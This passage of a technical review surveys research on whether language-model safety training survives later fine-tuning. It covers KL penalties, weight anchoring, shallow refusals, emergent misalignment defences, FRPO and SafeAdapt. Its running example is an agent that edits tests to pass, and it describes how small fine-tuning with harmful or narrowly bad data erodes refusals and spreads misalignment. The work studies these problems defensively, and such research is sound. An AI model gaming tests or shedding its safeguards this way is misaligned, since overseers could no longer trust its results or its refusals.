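new weights = old weights + α × (update direction) − αλ × (old weights − starting weights).

Here α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the pull. With α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, each update removes half a per cent of the distance the weights have travelled so far. The researchers combined this pull with evolution strategies, a training method that adds random noise to copies of the model, scores each copy, and moves the weights toward the copies that scored best.

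If no update direction is longer than Γ, the anchor keeps the weights within Γ/λ, or 0.1Γ, of their starting point. Without it, the limit is αΓ times the number of updates, which reaches 5Γ after 10,000 updates. Like a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, the anchor prevents small steps from adding up indefinitely. But Latif and colleagues tested their model after only 150 updates, when the anchor reduces the limit only from 0.075Γ to 0.053Γ.

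The anchored run had an unsafe rate of 9.9 per cent without the guardrail, compared with 13.8 per cent for an otherwise identical run without the anchor, a difference of 3.8 points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.1). The anchored model also kept nearly all its accuracy in mathematics, solving 185 of the 200 problems. These two runs used only 30 training requests, half of them harmless.

The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The original model's unsafe rate was 15.4 per cent, so the anchor can't have worked simply by preserving a lower rate. Latif and colleagues suggest that the anchor protected internal features involved in refusing, and they describe a test of this idea but did not run it. They trained each version only once, used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to grade both training and test answers, and had already tested earlier runs on the same 200 prompts.

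Limiting weight movement also doesn't guarantee a limit on harm. That would require knowing how quickly the unsafe rate can change as the weights move, which Latif and colleagues did not estimate. A small weight change in a sensitive direction can have a large effect. Shenfeld and colleagues also found, in a small experiment, that weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. The anchor covers every prompt, but it gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changes on any one of them.

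*ThinkSafe* (2026) takes a more direct approach by training a reasoning model on its own responses to harmful and harmless requests. It instructs the model to refuse the harmful requests, then combines the resulting reasoning and refusals with the model's ordinary answers to the harmless ones. Training on text in the model's own style should disturb its reasoning less than training on another model's text, though *ThinkSafe* notes that KL from the target data doesn't determine later performance by itself.

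To measure what a reference penalty contributes, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and compare unsafe rates on prompts outside the training data. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Latif and colleagues report this comparison for a KL penalty. The two evolution-strategy runs come closest, since they differ only in the anchor. However, that anchor acts on the weights, and the runs trained the model to be safer rather than to solve another task.

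## Do safety behaviours survive later fine-tuning?

Customers who fine-tune a released model don't have to keep the developer's reference policy or KL penalty. Even if they use a KL penalty, the model can lose its constraints. Suppose a developer trains the agent in the running example with β = 0.43, so that it edits the tests about 0.1 per cent of the time. A customer then continues RL on the same reward, using the released model as the reference and β = 0.1. At the new optimum, the agent edits the tests about 96 per cent of the time.

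Many customers fine-tune on example answers instead of a reward, and this can make a model less safe even when the examples have nothing to do with the behaviour the developer wanted to preserve. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) found that training on ordinary instructions and answers, with no malicious content, made a model more harmful in several categories. They also cite earlier work in which 10 to 100 harmful examples badly damaged a model's safeguards while leaving its general abilities intact.

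### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues offer an explanation for this fragility in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (ICLR 2025). They found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Text that begins by declining a request usually goes on declining it, so the rest of a refusal follows easily from its opening. If the answer opens by complying, safety training does much less to stop it from continuing.

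A small change at the start of the answer can therefore undo a refusal. Suppose a model begins 99 per cent of its answers to some harmful request with a refusal, and fine-tuning cuts that to 10 per cent without affecting any later token. The KL divergence from the original model is about 3.8 nats. Averaged over a 400-token answer, that is less than 0.01 nats per token, which would look negligible in a training log.

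Qi and colleagues propose a fine-tuning loss that limits how far the model can depart from the original at each token of the answer. The limit is tight on the first few tokens and loose afterwards, so the customer's examples can still teach the model new content. This suits refusals, which normally come at the start. It would do little to restrain the test-editing agent, which might write hundreds of tokens of acceptable code before it edits the tests. The customer, or the company running the fine-tuning, also has to agree to use the loss.

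### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on a narrow bad task can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences that a company selling fine-tuning as a service could use. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence.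 An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

They compared five kinds of defence, all applied during fine-tuning:

- A KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the customer's own training examples.
- LDIFS, a penalty on the distance between the two models' internal activations.
- A persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training. The weights then don't need to shift in that direction to fit the bad data, and the trainer removes the vector afterwards.
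- Inoculation prompting, which has a similar aim but uses a system message telling the model that it is an evil assistant.
- Interleaving, which mixes ordinary instruction-following examples into the customer's data, either at random or selected by a score.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the smaller model. Before any fine-tuning, the figure was 0.08 per cent.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
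|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| KL penalty (weight 0.1) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| Interleaving, random (5% extra data) | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Interleaving, selected (5% extra data) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90 per cent of the misalignment on every dataset. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between methods may be noise. For example, the paper reports two scores for the same KL setting on the legal data, 2.2 and 3.0 per cent.

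#### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty also made the model learn less from the training data. To test whether a defence lets customers teach a model what they want, Kaczér and colleagues measured how often each model gave bad answers on the topic it was trained on. With the penalty, this rate fell from 52 to 26 per cent for code and from 23 to 9 per cent for legal advice.

Raising the penalty's weight mostly reduced both the learning of the narrow task and the misalignment on unrelated questions. On the medical data, a weight of 0.03 left bad medical advice at 53 per cent, about the same as with no penalty, but 10 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned. A weight of 0.3 eliminated the unrelated misalignment but also cut bad medical advice to 7 per cent. The trade-off was milder on the code data, where a weight of 0.03 removed most of the unrelated misalignment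 and barely affected the narrow task.

Performance on a harmless task can suffer in the same way if the task conflicts with the model's learned behaviour. OpSwap is a set of algebra problems in which the arithmetic symbols exchange meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved between 30 and 38 per cent of the problems in three such versions. With the KL penalty at a weight of 0.1, it solved at most 1 per cent. None of the other defences had this problem. Yet on questions about texts in Faroese, a language that models seldom see in training, the penalty slightly improved the score, from 41.6 to 44.6 per cent. Faroese requires a lot of new knowledge without requiring the model to give answers it previously treated as wrong.

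Kaczér and colleagues also used RL (GRPO) to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, and measured its accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO, no defence | 90.7% |
| With KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| With KL penalty, β = 1.0 | 61.3% |
| With persona vector, strength 5 | 38.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
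| With random interleaving, 20% | 93.7% |

Adding the persona vector, which worked well in supervised training, ruined the RL run. In RL the model learns from its own answers, and the added vector changes those answers. This test measured only how well the model learned mathematics, so it doesn't show whether any of the defences prevents emergent misalignment during RL.

#### Why selected examples did best

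Kaczér and colleagues rate selected interleaving as the best method overall. To choose the examples, they took several models that they had deliberately misaligned and compared them with the aligned model on a large set of ordinary answers. Apart from a small correction term, each answer's score is

(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model.

If the misaligned models have an average loss of 1.5 nats per token on an answer and the aligned model has a loss of 1.0, the score is 0.5. High-scoring answers are those that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Including them in the training data means that a general shift towards bad behaviour raises the loss on those answers, so the shift is no longer an easy way to fit the customer's examples. The narrow task conflicts much less with the high-scoring answers, and the model learned the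 task about as well as it did with no defence.

Selecting the extra examples also kept more of the answers coherent. After legal fine-tuning with 20 per cent extra data, a third of the answers were incoherent when the examples were random, compared with 13 per cent when they were selected. At first, many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. They chose examples without using misaligned models from the customer's own domain, which suggests a provider could prepare the extra data in advance.

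The advantage over the KL penalty is less clear for the larger model. With 5 per cent extra data, between 4.0 and 7.9 per cent of its answers were misaligned after training on the three advice datasets, compared with 2.5 to 5.8 per cent with the KL penalty. Selected interleaving needed 50 per cent extra data to bring the rate below 0.5 per cent on every dataset.

Extra data may also work partly through superficial features. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately, largely because response lengths differed. When the researchers matched the lengths while preserving the content, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

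### Narrow misalignment is possible but unstable

Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the customer's own examples, so it directly opposed what those examples taught. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why the bad behaviour spreads in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. In a research update on the Alignment Forum, two of them report using a KL penalty to preserve the model's behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but not misaligned answers to general questions.

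A narrowly misaligned model is therefore possible, but ordinary fine-tuning tends not to produce one. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment is a more efficient and more stable solution. Kaczér and colleagues summarise this as general misalignment requiring a smaller change in the weights than misalignment on one topic. A commenter on the research update suggested that this is because a narrow policy has to connect the topic of the question to the kind of answer, while a change of personality applies whatever the question is.

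The KL penalty's effect did not last. In the same work, Kaczér and colleagues report that a very small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to generalise. The penalty had held the model at a solution that it soon left under ordinary training. Tests on general questions before that further training would have found little wrong with the model.

### A penalty that tightens on risky data

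Goel and colleagues try to avoid the cost of a uniform penalty by varying its strength during fine-tuning. At each step t, a safety critic gives the current data a risk score sₜ between 0 and 1. The loss is then

(1 − βₜ) × (imitation loss) + βₜ × KL(model||reference), where βₜ = β_min + (β_max − β_min) sₜ.

If β_min were 0.1 and β_max 0.9, training would put 90 per cent of the weight on learning the customer's examples when a batch had no apparent risk, and 90 per cent on staying close to the original model when a batch had the maximum risk.

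They built two critics. One is a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations after the prompt, before the model starts its answer. It separated harmful from harmless inputs with an AUROC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The other is a separate language model that judges generated answers, which takes more computation but can recognise harm that depends on context.

The test of the method used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. The average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeeded, was 3.9 per cent before fine-tuning, 97 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.4 per cent after fine-tuning with the adaptive penalty. An existing method, constrained supervised fine-tuning, brought the rate down to 8.8 per cent, so most of the protection didn't depend on adapting the penalty. Three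 other defences left the rate between 59 and 89 per cent.

When every fine-tuning example is harmful, a defence can succeed by preventing the model from learning anything. Mixed data is a better test. Goel and colleagues report attack success rates of 1 to 9 per cent as the harmful share of the data ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, while performance on ordinary tasks stayed competitive.

The method depends on the accuracy of its critic. The classifier's input is the prompt, not the answer that the customer wants the model to learn. In the advice datasets that cause emergent misalignment, the questions are harmless and only the answers are bad, so the classifier would probably rate these examples as safe, which would loosen the penalty. The judge might do better if it can detect subtly harmful advice.

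### Training against the worst nearby policy

All the defences so far need the cooperation of whoever does the later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead try to make the model robust before its release. Their method, FRPO, assumes that later fine-tuning will produce some policy Q within a KL distance ρ of the released policy π. It then trains π to maximise

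(lowest expected reward of any such Q) − β KL(π||reference).

The worst Q has a familiar form. It is π tilted by exp(−r/λ), which is the tilting formula with the reward's sign reversed, and λ depends on ρ. Substituting it gives a robust reward that the trainer can estimate from ordinary samples:

−λ ln( average of exp(−r/λ) under π ).

When λ is very large, the robust reward equals the average reward, and FRPO becomes ordinary GRPO. A smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, and gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time. Its average reward is 0.99, but at λ = 0.2 its robust reward is about 0.82. Training therefore puts much more pressure on the model to eliminate the remaining harmful answers, which later fine-tuning could otherwise make more common.

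#### What the tests found

Sabbaghi and colleagues used either GRPO or FRPO to give two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, safety training on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained the models further, using either supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics, or RL for helpfulness. After supervised fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. Both learned the new task about equally well, and the Mistral versions scored 56.2 and 55.5 per cent on mathematics. FRPO also preserved the safety reward better in 48 other combinations of dataset, learning rate and fine-tuning method.

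Safety behaviours held up less well under RL for helpfulness. Answers grew longer, including answers to harmful requests, and safety declined in every model. A smaller λ preserved more safety but slightly reduced helpfulness.

FRPO can protect abilities as well as refusals. The researchers used GRPO and FRPO to train models to about 73 per cent accuracy in mathematics, then fine-tuned them to write code. Mathematics accuracy fell to 42.3 per cent for the GRPO model and 64.5 per cent for the best FRPO model. The two ended with almost the same coding score.

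These results support the method better than its theory does. In the derivation, ρ limits the KL of a whole answer, but the researchers chose its value from per-token measurements of 0.02 to 0.3 nats, which add up to 4 to 60 nats over a 200-token answer. By their approximation, λ = 0.2 and the reward spread they measured in safety training correspond to a ρ of about 0.06 nats for the whole answer. Reversing a refusal at the first token, as in the earlier example, takes about 3.8 nats. The formal worst case therefore covers much less change than the fine-tuning they tested.

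The fine-tuning data in these tests was also benign, and safety still declined under FRPO, though more slowly. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that their KL range is wide enough because models lose general helpfulness beyond it. That is reassuring for ordinary customers, but someone who wants harmful answers may not mind a less helpful model, and can also train on harmful examples.

#### More distance, more durable safety

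The researchers also varied β during safety training, considering only settings that preserved helpfulness and the variety of the model's outputs. Among these, a smaller β, which let the model move further from its reference policy, gave a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. They explain that a tight limit on this movement leaves too little room to find a safe policy for which nearby policies are also safe.

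The reference policy in this experiment was the model before safety training, and neither Mistral nor Qwen2.5 had strong safeguards at that point. A strong penalty therefore held the model near a policy that was not very safe. A weaker penalty may also just have let it learn to refuse more thoroughly. The result counts against using a low KL during safety training as a sign that the safety will last, but it doesn't mean that distance from the reference policy is good in itself.

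### A certified region of weights

A hard limit on the weights can give a real guarantee, at least in small environments. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, start with a policy that is already safe on its original task and proceed in three steps:

1. They list every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the actions that are safe there.
2. They compute a range for each weight, as wide as possible, such that every policy within the ranges is safe in every listed state. To check this, they carry the ranges through the network and find the worst output that could result.
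3. They train on the new task with PPO and, after each update, move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

A policy passes the check in a state with n safe actions if those actions have a combined probability above n/(n + 1). The most likely safe action then has a probability above 1/(n + 1), while the unsafe actions have a combined probability below 1/(n + 1), so the most likely action overall is safe. Because every update ends inside the ranges, this holds for any new reward and any number of updates.

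Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid games, with ten seeds each. In one, the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They trained it on one layout, then on a second, and checked whether it could still cross the first safely. With ordinary PPO, 10 per cent of episodes on the old layout were safe, compared with 60 per cent with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task, and 100 per cent with SafeAdapt. All three methods learned the new layout perfectly. On the largest lake, 8 squares by 8, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task.

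In the second game, the agent collects apples, some of them poisoned. Every method had perfectly safe episodes on the old layout, but PPO and elastic weight consolidation still preferred an unsafe action in about 7 per cent of the states where one was available. Their episodes happened not to pass through those states, so a test based only on episodes would have missed the difference.

The guarantee covers only the original task, so it doesn't protect the agent from new hazards in the next one. It also requires a complete list of dangerous states, which is feasible on a small grid but not for the prompts a language model might receive. The range calculation becomes less precise in deeper networks, which shrinks the region training can move in.

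The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action. In the running example, with one safe action and one unsafe one, a policy with a 49 per cent probability of editing the tests passes the check. An agent using this policy would never edit the tests if it always took its most likely action, but would edit them almost half the time if it sampled its actions, as language models usually do.
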